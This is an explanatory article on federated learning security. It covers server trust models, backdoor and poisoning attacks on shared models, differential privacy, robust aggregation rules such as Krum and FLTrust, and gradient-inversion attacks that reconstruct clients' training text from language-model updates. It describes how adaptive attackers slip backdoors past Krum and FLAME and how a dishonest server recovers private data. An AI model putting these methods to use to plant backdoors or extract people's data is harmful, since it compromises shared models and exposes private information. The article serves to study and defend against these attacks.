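# Federated learning with and without a trusted server: threat models and client-side defences

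## How federated learning works and what the server is trusted to do

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server, or aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train keyboard and photo models without copying people's messages and pictures into a data centre.

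Google later used the technique for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android phones, and Apple used it for speech recognition in Siri. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this the cross-device setting, in which the clients are phones or other small devices. There may be billions of them, and each is online only some of the time. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. Hospitals in a joint project usually know who else has joined, but phone owners don't, and they depend on the server for nearly everything their devices learn about the training.

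McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much trust the server needs, and for what, depends on what it does in each round.

### One training round

Avent and colleagues give a template that fits most systems:

1. The server picks a cohort, the set of clients that will take part in this round. A phone normally offers itself only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
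2. The server sends the cohort the current weights, the numbers that define the model, along with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its local data.
4. The clients return their updates. Once enough have arrived, the server may drop the stragglers.
5. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts again.

In step 3 a client begins from the current weights $w_t$ and improves them by gradient descent. It takes a small batch $b$ of its own examples, works out which direction of change would lower the prediction error $\ell$, and moves the weights a short way in that direction, with $\eta$ as the step size:

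$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The client repeats this for all its batches, perhaps several times over, and ends with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average over the cohort $S_t$, in which a client with more training examples $n_k$ counts for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Clients can instead send only the change $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, since the server knows $w_t$ and can add the averaged change to it. This procedure is the Federated Averaging algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. They wrote the sum over all clients, but when only a cohort takes part, the shares must add up to one within the cohort.

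In a cohort of three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, the shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server cannot see the data, so it relies on the counts that clients report. If the smallest client reports 9,100 examples instead of 100, its share rises to 0.91. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) mentions inflating these counts as a way for compromised clients to gain influence.

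Letting clients take many local steps before they report reduces communication. On a next-word prediction task built from 10 million social-media posts, with 200 clients per round, McMahan and colleagues reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for a baseline in which clients sent back a single gradient. Averaging the clients' models works only because they all start from the same weights. When the same researchers averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly, but with a shared start it performed better than either original network. The method therefore requires every client to accept the weights the server sends.

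A typical phone deployment uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to Avent and colleagues. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on Google's older round-based system that trained a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with cohorts of 6,500 devices. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the run, of which 8.5 million contributed and 20.5 million never received a task from the server.

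Clients also differ in the data they hold. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's examples look like a random draw from the whole population, and non-IID when they don't, which is the normal case for phones. McMahan and colleagues compared the two by dividing a set of handwritten digits among 100 clients, 600 images each. Every client got a random mix in the IID version, while most clients got only two of the ten digits in the non-IID version. With otherwise identical settings, an image-recognition network reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the IID split and 229 rounds on the non-IID split. Non-IID data also make security harder, because a corrupted update is harder to detect when honest clients send very different updates. Nguyen and colleagues trace the poisoning problem to this difficulty.

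### What the server controls

Running these rounds gives the server six powers:

- It sets the weights that clients receive, and supplies the program they run.
- It chooses the cohort.
- It admits new clients to the pool.
- It sees the updates, unless some further protection hides them.
- It computes the new model.
- It adds the noise, where the system relies on noise for privacy.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, stress that a server can use its control over weights, cohorts and admissions against clients at any time. Control over admissions matters most if the server lets in sybils, which are fake clients controlled by an attacker. To show that this is possible in practice, they cite a research project in which Google researchers put 189 sybil devices into the live training of Gboard,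 the Android keyboard, alongside real users' devices.

A server that sees a client's updates can learn about the client's data from them. In their original paper, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple language model with one input for each word in the vocabulary. If a client sends the total gradient over its data, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They expected larger networks and sums over many gradients to offer "a harder target", but allowed that attacks remained possible. Boenisch and colleagues distinguish confidentiality from privacy, because federated learning keeps the raw data on the device but nothing in its basic design stops the updates from leaking what the data contain.

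Clients cannot easily check any of this. In the cross-device setting they can talk only to the server, so two phones have no independent way to compare the weights they received or find out who else is in the cohort. Avent and colleagues note that even cryptographic protections may have to rely on the server to pass keys between clients honestly. With Google's older system, according to Daly and colleagues, a phone's owner could opt out of training and, with substantial effort, inspect the software on the phone, but could not verify what ran on the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) had already listed this among the main unsolved problems of production systems in general.

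### Trusted, curious and malicious servers

Whether a defence works depends on what one assumes about the server. Avent and colleagues define the adversary at the server as anyone with root access to the machine, meaning full administrative control, "either by design or by compromising the device". An intruder or employee who gains this access can therefore be an adversary even if the company running the server is honest.

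A trusted server follows the protocol and does not misuse what it sees.

An honest-but-curious server also follows the protocol, but tries to learn about clients from what it receives. Daly and colleagues (2024) describe this as modelling an attacker who cannot write and deploy new code on the server, but may store all the incoming data and analyse it at leisure. *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* (2023) describes a more restricted attacker, who may keep and process each user's updates separately, but may not change the model's architecture or send out weights that differ from those of the real shared model.

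A malicious server need not follow the training protocol. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, lists altering the model's parameters, changing its architecture and distorting the training process among the methods such a server can use. The server can also pick the clients for a round in a way that exposes one target.

Boenisch and colleagues add a variant, the "occasionally malicious" server, which misbehaves in only a few rounds. This keeps the attack inconspicuous, and the operator still gets a useful model. They also think it fits a plausible insider threat. Changing a company's code generally takes the approval of only two or three employees, who could collude for a few rounds without the company's knowledge.

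Their server is malicious even though it never performs an operation that the protocol forbids. Setting weights, choosing a cohort and admitting clients are all part of its job. Honest-but-curious is commonly defined as "follows the protocol", but if the protocol lets the server choose the cohort, a server that picks one real person and several hundred sybils also follows the protocol. The definition therefore has to cover how the server uses its discretion. A privacy guarantee "against an honest-but-curious server" does not apply once the server chooses weights or cohorts to target a victim.

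### Stolen data and poisoned models

Attackers in federated learning want one of two things: the clients' data, or influence over the model.

The server is the attacker best placed to steal data because it receives messages from every client in every round. A malicious client sees only the models sent out in the rounds it joins. People who only use the finished model see even less, though a model can memorise some of its training data and reveal it.

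Poisoning means corrupting the shared model, and the suspected attackers are usually clients. An attacker who controls a client can tamper with its training data, such as by changing labels, or edit the update before sending it. Researchers often assume the worst case, Byzantine clients, which may send any update at all. A benign client follows the protocol, trains on unmanipulated data and does not collude with an attacker.

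Some poisoning simply ruins the model. A backdoor is more selective: the model behaves normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a street-sign detector that works well in general but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit. Two numbers measure how well such an attack has gone. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs $\tilde{D}$ that the model $f$ assigns to the attacker's target class $\tau$. Main-task accuracy (MTA) is the share of ordinary test examples $D$ that it still gets right:

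$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|} \sum_{x \in \tilde{D}} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = \tau], \qquad \mathrm{MTA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A detector that misreads 95 of 100 stop signs with stickers and correctly reads 92 of 100 ordinary signs has an ASR of 95% and an MTA of 92%. The attacker wants both to be high, because a drop in ordinary accuracy would reveal the attack. A defender wants to lower the ASR without lowering the MTA.

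Nguyen and colleagues observe that most published backdoor attacks assume an honest server and one or more malicious clients. Averaging weakens these attacks by diluting the malicious updates with everyone else's. A malicious server avoids this dilution because it writes the shared weights itself, so it can insert a backdoor without sending any fake updates.

Defending against one threat can interfere with defending against the other. Robust aggregation combines updates in ways that limit the influence of a bad minority, which usually requires the server to compare individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides those individual updates from the server and reveals only their sum.

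### Differential privacy

The standard way to quantify a privacy leak is differential privacy (DP). It puts a bound on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an output, whoever looks at that output and whatever else they know. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a randomised procedure, such as a whole training run, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that are identical except that one of them lacks all the records of a single client. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

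$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

So any result that training might produce with a person's data must be almost as likely without it. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much the likelihood can change. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ an outcome can become at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ about 2.7 times. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, interpret $\delta$ as essentially a cap on the probability that someone's privacy loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. Many other definitions let $D$ and $D'$ differ in only one record. Avent and colleagues use the stronger version given here, user-level privacy, because one phone may contribute many examples.

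Training takes thousands of rounds, and each round uses some of the privacy budget. Engineers therefore often track the total privacy loss with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), because the values of its parameter $\rho$ add up over successive computations. For each computation, the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions may not exceed $\rho\alpha$ at any order $\alpha > 1$.

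To get such a guarantee, the server first clips each update, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit $C$. It then sums the clipped updates and adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$:

$$\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Clipping caps how far any one client can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. A larger $\sigma$ gives more privacy and usually a less accurate model. In 2024 Daly and colleagues reported that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models trained with noise on the server, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, or $\rho$ between 0.0144 and 1.86. The strictest $\varepsilon$ limits the change in likelihood to a factor of 2.7, while the loosest allows a factor of roughly 880,000, which is a weak formal guarantee.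 These are worst-case bounds, and actual leakage may be far smaller.

This arrangement, central DP, protects people against whoever receives the model, but not against the server, which holds the updates before it adds noise. Clients also have to trust the server to add the noise at all. In the alternatives, clients add the noise themselves. Each client in local DP adds all the noise its own protection requires, while each client in distributed DP adds a small share that is adequate only when combined with the others.

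### Server-side and client-side defences

Nguyen and colleagues classify backdoor defences by whether they require a trusted server. Server-side defences assume that the server "can be trusted as a collector and aggregator" of the clients' updates, while client-side defences aim to keep the model robust without that assumption. The same distinction applies to privacy, where central differential privacy (DP) is a server-side defence and local DP is a client-side one.

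"Client-side" can mean that a defence runs on the clients or that it doesn't rely on the server, and a defence may fit one sense but not the other. BaFFle, one of the systems in the survey, has selected clients test the new shared model on their private data and report whether it looks backdoored. However, the server collects the reports and decides whether to reject the model, so a dishonest server can ignore them. FL-WBC is also hard to classify. It perturbs vulnerable parts of the model during client training, yet Nguyen and colleagues group it with the defences that act during aggregation. Clients can perturb the model without the server's help, but the server still averages their updates.

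Conversely, a server-side defence can reduce how much clients must trust the operator. Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues presented in 2026, does nearly all its work on the server. Phones upload encrypted training data, which only programs named in a public log can decrypt. These programs run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that can prove to outsiders which code they are running. Clients therefore need not trust the operator to leave their data alone or to add the noise, provided that the hardware does not leak secrets and someone reads the published programs.

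## Defences the server runs and why they need an honest server

Plain averaging gives no protection against even one Byzantine client. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker sends 50. The mean is 10.8, although every honest value is close to 1. An attacker who knows the other updates can move the mean to any target $U$ by sending $5U$ minus the sum of the other four. For a target of 10.8, that is $54 - 4 = 50$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can do the same to any weighted sum with fixed, nonzero weights.

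Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few bad updates cannot move so far.

### Median and trimmed mean

To take the median, the server sorts the five numbers and keeps the middle one, which is 1.0. The attacker could send 50 million instead of 50 without changing the result. But the median fails once attackers are in the majority. If three of the five clients send 50 and the honest ones send 0.9 and 1.1, the sorted list is 0.9, 1.1, 50, 50, 50, and the median is 50.

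A real update has one entry for each weight in the model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each entry separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of all the clients' values for the first weight, then for the second, and so on. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ values for each weight $j$ and averages the set $U_j$ that remains:

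$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the server drops 0.9 and 50 from the example and averages the other three values to get about 1.03. The guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least the share of malicious clients, so the server has to estimate an upper limit on that share in advance, which the median does not require.

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on handwritten digits divided among 40 machines, two of which trained on false labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). With no attack, a simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy using plain averaging. Under attack, its accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

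Neither rule removes the attackers' influence entirely. For $m$ malicious clients among $n$, each holding $N$ examples, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\frac{m}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term is sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The $m/n$ term comes from the attackers and stays the same as long as their share of the clients does. With 1,000 clients, a tenth of them malicious, the $m/n$ term is about three times the sampling error.

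*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, without strong assumptions about how the data is distributed, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can grow with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, that is up to 1,000 times the error of the best known rules. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median also assumes, in practice, far more clients than weights, but the reverse is true when a neural network is trained on a few thousand phones.

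Non-IID data can cause a different problem, even without an attacker. Suppose three honest clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ because each client's data affect a different weight. The median of every coordinate is 0, so the model learns nothing from any of the clients.

### Krum

With Krum, the server compares whole updates instead of single weights. Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. The server first sets an upper limit $m$ on the number of malicious clients among the $n$ in the cohort. It then takes three steps:

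1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

In the example of five clients with $m = 1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, the updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and the attacker's 50 scores about 4,792. The server therefore applies 1.0.

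Counting only near neighbours stops attackers from helping each other. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends 100 and another sends 17.5. The mean of all seven is 17.5, and the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so a server that counted every distance would pick 17.5. Krum with $m = 2$ gives 17.5 a score of about 813, compared with 0.01 for an honest update of 1.0.

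Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2m + 2$, or equivalently $n - m - 2 > m$, which means that each update's score uses more neighbours than there are attackers. Every score therefore includes at least one distance to an honest update. Without that distance, colluding attackers could send identical updates, score zero and be selected. The condition allows 3 malicious clients among 10, 8 among 20 or 23 among 50, but a randomly drawn cohort can exceed the limit even when the whole population does not.

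Blanchard and colleagues also require the honest updates to agree closely. Their typical distance from the true gradient must be smaller than the length of that gradient divided by a factor $\eta$:

$$\eta(n,m) = \sqrt{2\left(n - m + \frac{m(n-m-2) + m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)}$$

With 20 clients, $\eta$ is about 9.5 for four attackers and 28 for eight. Larger batches reduce random noise in clients' gradients, but not the differences caused by non-IID data. The condition also becomes harder to meet late in training because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution.

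Krum discards most of the honest clients' work because the server applies only one update. Multi-Krum, a variant from the same paper, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Engineers often preferred it even though no one had proved it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

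### Filtering by similarity

Other defences look for suspicious clients and remove them or give their updates less weight. Many compare the directions of two updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposed.

*SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes two early filters that make nearly opposite assumptions about how attackers differ from honest clients. Auror assumes that honest clients resemble one another. The server finds the weights on which clients split into two clearly separate groups, clusters the clients on those weights and trusts the larger cluster. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients differ, while sybils working for the same attacker act alike. The server therefore adds up each client's updates over many rounds and reduces the influence of clients whose totals are too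 similar.

Each assumption can therefore penalise honest people. Auror may flag a phone as an outlier because its owner writes in a rare dialect, and FoolsGold may classify two honest phones as sybils because their data is very similar.

In FLAME, a more recent system, the server clusters updates by direction and drops those outside the main cluster, scales long updates down to the median length, and adds noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. In FLDetector, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, the server predicts each client's next update from its past ones and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from its predictions.

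### Scoring against clean data

The rules so far assume that most clients are honest, or at least that attackers behave differently from honest clients. A server with a small dataset known to be clean can instead use it to evaluate each update individually.

In FLTrust, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the server trains on its clean data to produce a reference update $g_0$. Each client update $g_i$ gets a trust score $s_i$, its cosine similarity to the reference, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

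$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i, \qquad s_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

Suppose three of five clients are attackers that send −50, the other two send 0.9 and 1.1, and the server's reference update is 1.0. The median is −50. FLTrust gives the three attackers a score of zero and rescales the two honest updates to 1.0, so the result is 1.0.

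*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) scores whole models instead of directions. The server uses its own clean data to measure the prediction error of each client's model, splits the models into a low-error group and a high-error group, and averages those in the low-error group. The method needs an honest server and at least one honest client, but no estimate of the number of attackers.

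Their argument covers the simplest case, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest error on the clean data. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible gap between a model's error on the clean data and its true error. Whatever the attackers send, the chosen model does at least as well on the clean data as the honest ones, so its true error is at most the honest models' average plus $2\delta$. $\delta$ shrinks as the clean data set grows.

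Kritharakis and colleagues tested the new method with ten clients, five of which turned malicious at round 15 of 50. The data were IID, and the attackers did not coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy without an attack was 67.0%. With the new method, it stayed between 64.9% and 65.5% when attackers flipped labels, reversed the signs of their updates or added noise. With the median, it fell to 33.2% under label flipping, 2.3% under sign reversal and 14.2% under added noise. Multi-Krum did about as well as the new method on CIFAR-10, but when attackers flipped labels on handwritten digits, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, compared with 98.4% for the new method.

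The comparison was uneven because five attackers among ten clients are too many for Krum's condition and leave the median without an honest majority, so the older rules' guarantees did not apply. The clean dataset was also fairly large. For the photographs, the server scored models on about 5,000 images, as many as each client held. Even so, the experiment shows that when clients place more trust in the server, they no longer have to rely on most of the other clients being honest. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could act as the server, which is easier to imagine among hospitals than among phones.

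Clean data are less useful against backdoors, because a backdoored model's error on them can be as low as an honest model's.

### How the rules hold up

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 settings. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data, and had clients send either a single gradient or the result of several local passes. Eight attacks edit updates to ruin the model. The other seven manipulate training data, and sometimes updates too, to make the model produce errors the attacker has chosen, usually through a backdoor. The table gives the average accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for the main rules, in per cent.

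| Rule | Accuracy under ruinous attacks, digits | Same, photographs | ASR of targeted attacks, digits | Same, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

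Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. FLTrust stayed close to these accuracies under untargeted attacks, but nearly half of the targeted attacks on photographs succeeded against it. Krum was good at stopping targeted attacks, but on digits it was less accurate than plain averaging under untargeted attacks.

Much of the damage came from non-IID data. When clients sent single gradients on the digits task, moving from IID to non-IID data cut the median's accuracy under the ruinous attacks from 91.9% to 52.3% and FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0%. FLTrust's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

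They also varied the number of attackers among 50 clients from 5 to 24. Krum's average accuracy under the ruinous attacks fell by about 35%, and FLTrust's by about 1%. Krum's condition allows at most 23 attackers, so the test with 24 exceeded its limit.

Most of the attacks in the benchmark use a fixed procedure. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a stronger attacker, who knows the server's rule and its settings, sees every honest update before sending anything, and adjusts the malicious updates accordingly. Among 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, one such attacker planted a backdoor with a 97.3% success rate under Krum. Two were enough against FLAME, with a 55.6% success rate, and against median-of-means, in which the server averages random groups of clients and takes the median of the group averages. Multi-Metrics, the most resistant existing defence tested, failed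 against four.

One attacker among 20 is well within Krum's limit, but the attack succeeds because the attacker submits a blend of the backdoored update and the honest average, using repeated trials to find the most harmful blend that Krum still selects. A rough calculation shows how far a malicious update can be from the average and still be selected. Let $s$ be the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. In a model with many weights, random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2s^2$. The squared distance between a malicious update at distance $r$ from the average and each honest update is only about $r^2 + s^2$, so the malicious update scores better than the honest ones whenever $r < s$. Krum's guarantee limits how far the chosen update can stray from the true gradient on average, but a backdoor can fit within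 that limit.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that such rules catch malicious updates far from the honest average but miss those close to it. Retraining the finished model on clean data has the opposite weakness, since it removes faint backdoors but not strong ones. They therefore combined the two approaches, with the server retraining on 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. With eight attackers among 20 clients, three combinations kept the backdoor's success rate below 50%, a lenient threshold that they set for a safe model. The rates were 13.7% with FLAME, 26.9% with Krum and 35.5% with Multi-Metrics. Accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for the undefended model. The method also depends on the server having clean data, which they say in effect treats the server as one trusted client.

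Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, likewise found no existing rule that withstood every attack. They proposed a server that switches between rules, and presented a new attack that does 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones.

### What the server must see and do

All these results assume that the server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a "reliable" server, Kritharakis and colleagues place theirs in a secure environment, and Yue and colleagues define the defender as the server itself. Each rule depends on the server in two ways:

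| Rule | What the server must see | What the server must do |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Every client's value for every weight | Sort the real values and apply the stated $\beta$ |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Every update, to compute the distances between them | Set a realistic $m$ and apply the lowest-scoring updates |
| Similarity filters | Every update, and in FoolsGold and FLDetector each client's history | Remove or reduce only the clients that the test flags |
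| Clean-data scoring | Every update or local model | Keep the reference data clean and score every client by them |

In their usual form, all these rules require the server to read individual updates in the clear. This is typical: Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 backdoor defences and found that all but two need to analyse every client's update. (Cryptographers have found ways to apply some robust rules to hidden updates, at a cost.)

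An honest-but-curious server can apply any of these rules correctly and still keep a copy of the updates it reads. Defending against poisoning in this way therefore gives the server the information it needs to steal client data. FoolsGold and FLDetector increase the risk because the server has to link each client's updates across rounds, so clients cannot take part anonymously. The noise in FLAME does not protect clients from the server, because the server adds it only after reading their updates, as in central DP.

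A malicious server can ignore the rule. In the example of five clients, it might promise to use the median and then publish 10.8, or any other number. The client that sent 0.9 sees only the new weights, not what the other four sent, so it cannot tell whether 10.8 is the median, the mean or a made-up number.

The server can also cheat while applying the rule correctly. It can admit enough sybils to outnumber the honest clients, so that the sybils control the median. Under Krum, it can choose a cohort that violates $n > 2m + 2$. Clean-data scoring is even easier to abuse because the server needs no fake clients. If it puts backdoored examples in its reference dataset, FLTrust will give the most weight to the updates that best match the backdoor.

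Blanchard and colleagues suggest running copies of the server on several machines, so that one faulty machine cannot corrupt the result. This protects against breakdowns or a single break-in, but not against an operator who controls all the copies. Every copy that applies the rule also has to read the updates. If the server sent all the updates to every client, the clients could check the result by recomputing the median or the Krum scores, but they could also read each other's updates.

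## How a dishonest server recovers client data, and whether clients can notice

A client's update depends on the client's training data. In some layers of a neural network, this dependence is so direct that the server can recover an input by division.

### From gradient to input

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and obtains $z = w \cdot x + b$. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, trace the leak to this formula. If the bias changes by a small amount, $z$ changes by the same amount. If a weight changes, $z$ changes by that amount times the matching input. For the prediction error $\ell$, the two gradients are therefore

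$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\, x = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}\, x$$

The weight gradient equals the bias gradient times the input. Suppose the input is $(2, 3)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradient is then $(1.0, 1.5)$, and a server that receives both can divide one by the other:

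$$\left(\frac{1.0}{0.5},\ \frac{1.5}{0.5}\right) = (2, 3)$$

The division fails only when the bias gradient is zero. For example, when $z$ is negative, the input doesn't activate a ReLU neuron (a very common type), so the neuron's output and both of its gradients are zero.

Clients normally average their gradients over a batch of examples, which blurs the result. Add a second input, $(4, 1)$, with a bias gradient of 0.3 and hence a weight gradient of $(1.2, 0.3)$. The averages are $(1.1, 0.9)$ for the weights and 0.4 for the bias, and dividing them gives $(2.75, 2.25)$, which is neither input. In general the server gets a mixture of all the inputs that activate the neuron:

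$$\sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\partial \ell_j / \partial b}{\sum_k \partial \ell_k / \partial b}$$

The mixture need not even lie between the inputs. If the second bias gradient were −0.3, the division would give $(-1, 6)$.

Blurring is not reliable protection, however. A layer may have a thousand neurons, each activated by a different subset of the batch, so the server receives many different mixtures and can recover an example exactly from any neuron that only that example activates. Recovery is harder when clients take several local steps, because the update then adds up gradients computed at slightly different weights. It is also harder in most image-recognition networks, where the fully connected layers come last, so the division returns the features that earlier layers extracted from a picture, not the picture itself.

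### Passive reconstruction

Passive attacks are those open to an honest-but-curious server. The classic one is a search, which Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, write as an optimisation problem. The server starts with random dummy data $(\check{x}, \check{y})$, computes the gradient $\check{g}$ that a client holding such data would send, and adjusts the data until $\check{g}$ is as close as possible to the real gradient $g$:

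$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{\check{x},\, \check{y}} \lVert \check{g} - g \rVert^2$$

The search works best early in training, while the model still generalises poorly. It also works better on images than on text, because pixel values, unlike words, can change gradually.

Newer attacks on language models narrow the search with algebra. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long vector. In a linear layer, the weight gradient is a sum of terms, each built from one token's vector, so the server can use it to compute the subspace that the batch's vectors span. In three dimensions, for example, the vectors of two tokens span a plane, and the vector of an unrelated token almost never lies in it. If a batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the server can rule out most of the vocabulary by discarding tokens whose vectors lie outside the subspace.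 DAGER, an attack from 2024, tests candidate tokens this way and can recover whole batches exactly.

DAGER performs poorly on long texts in large batches. Li and Li (2026) developed the attack in *SOMP* for this case. The server first uses the structure of the gradient to select likely tokens, then assembles them into candidate sentences, and finally looks for the small set of sentences whose gradients best add up to the one it received. Li and Li tested the attack on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much of the original text appears in the right order. With 4 reviews in a batch, the new attack scored 89.3 and DAGER 58.4. With 16, the scores were 76.4 and 31.6. The new attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. It also recovered substantial information after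 several local training steps.

Noise stops DAGER almost completely, because its exact test fails when the gradient is even slightly perturbed. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the test with a search for the vectors closest to the subspace. They attacked Gemma-3-4B using 16-token Wikipedia passages, with Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ added to every gradient entry. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores, which count recovered tokens in any order.

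| Passages in the batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every nonzero noise level. Noise and larger batches reinforce each other as defences. At $\sigma = 10^{-3}$, the server recovers most of a single passage but less than a fifth of a batch of eight. Kalikman and colleagues found that fine-tuning tolerated noise up to about $\sigma = 10^{-2}$ with little loss of accuracy, so clients could have added ten times the highest noise level in the table. The results give the noise scale but not $\varepsilon$, so it is hard to say what formal privacy guarantee would have stopped the attack.

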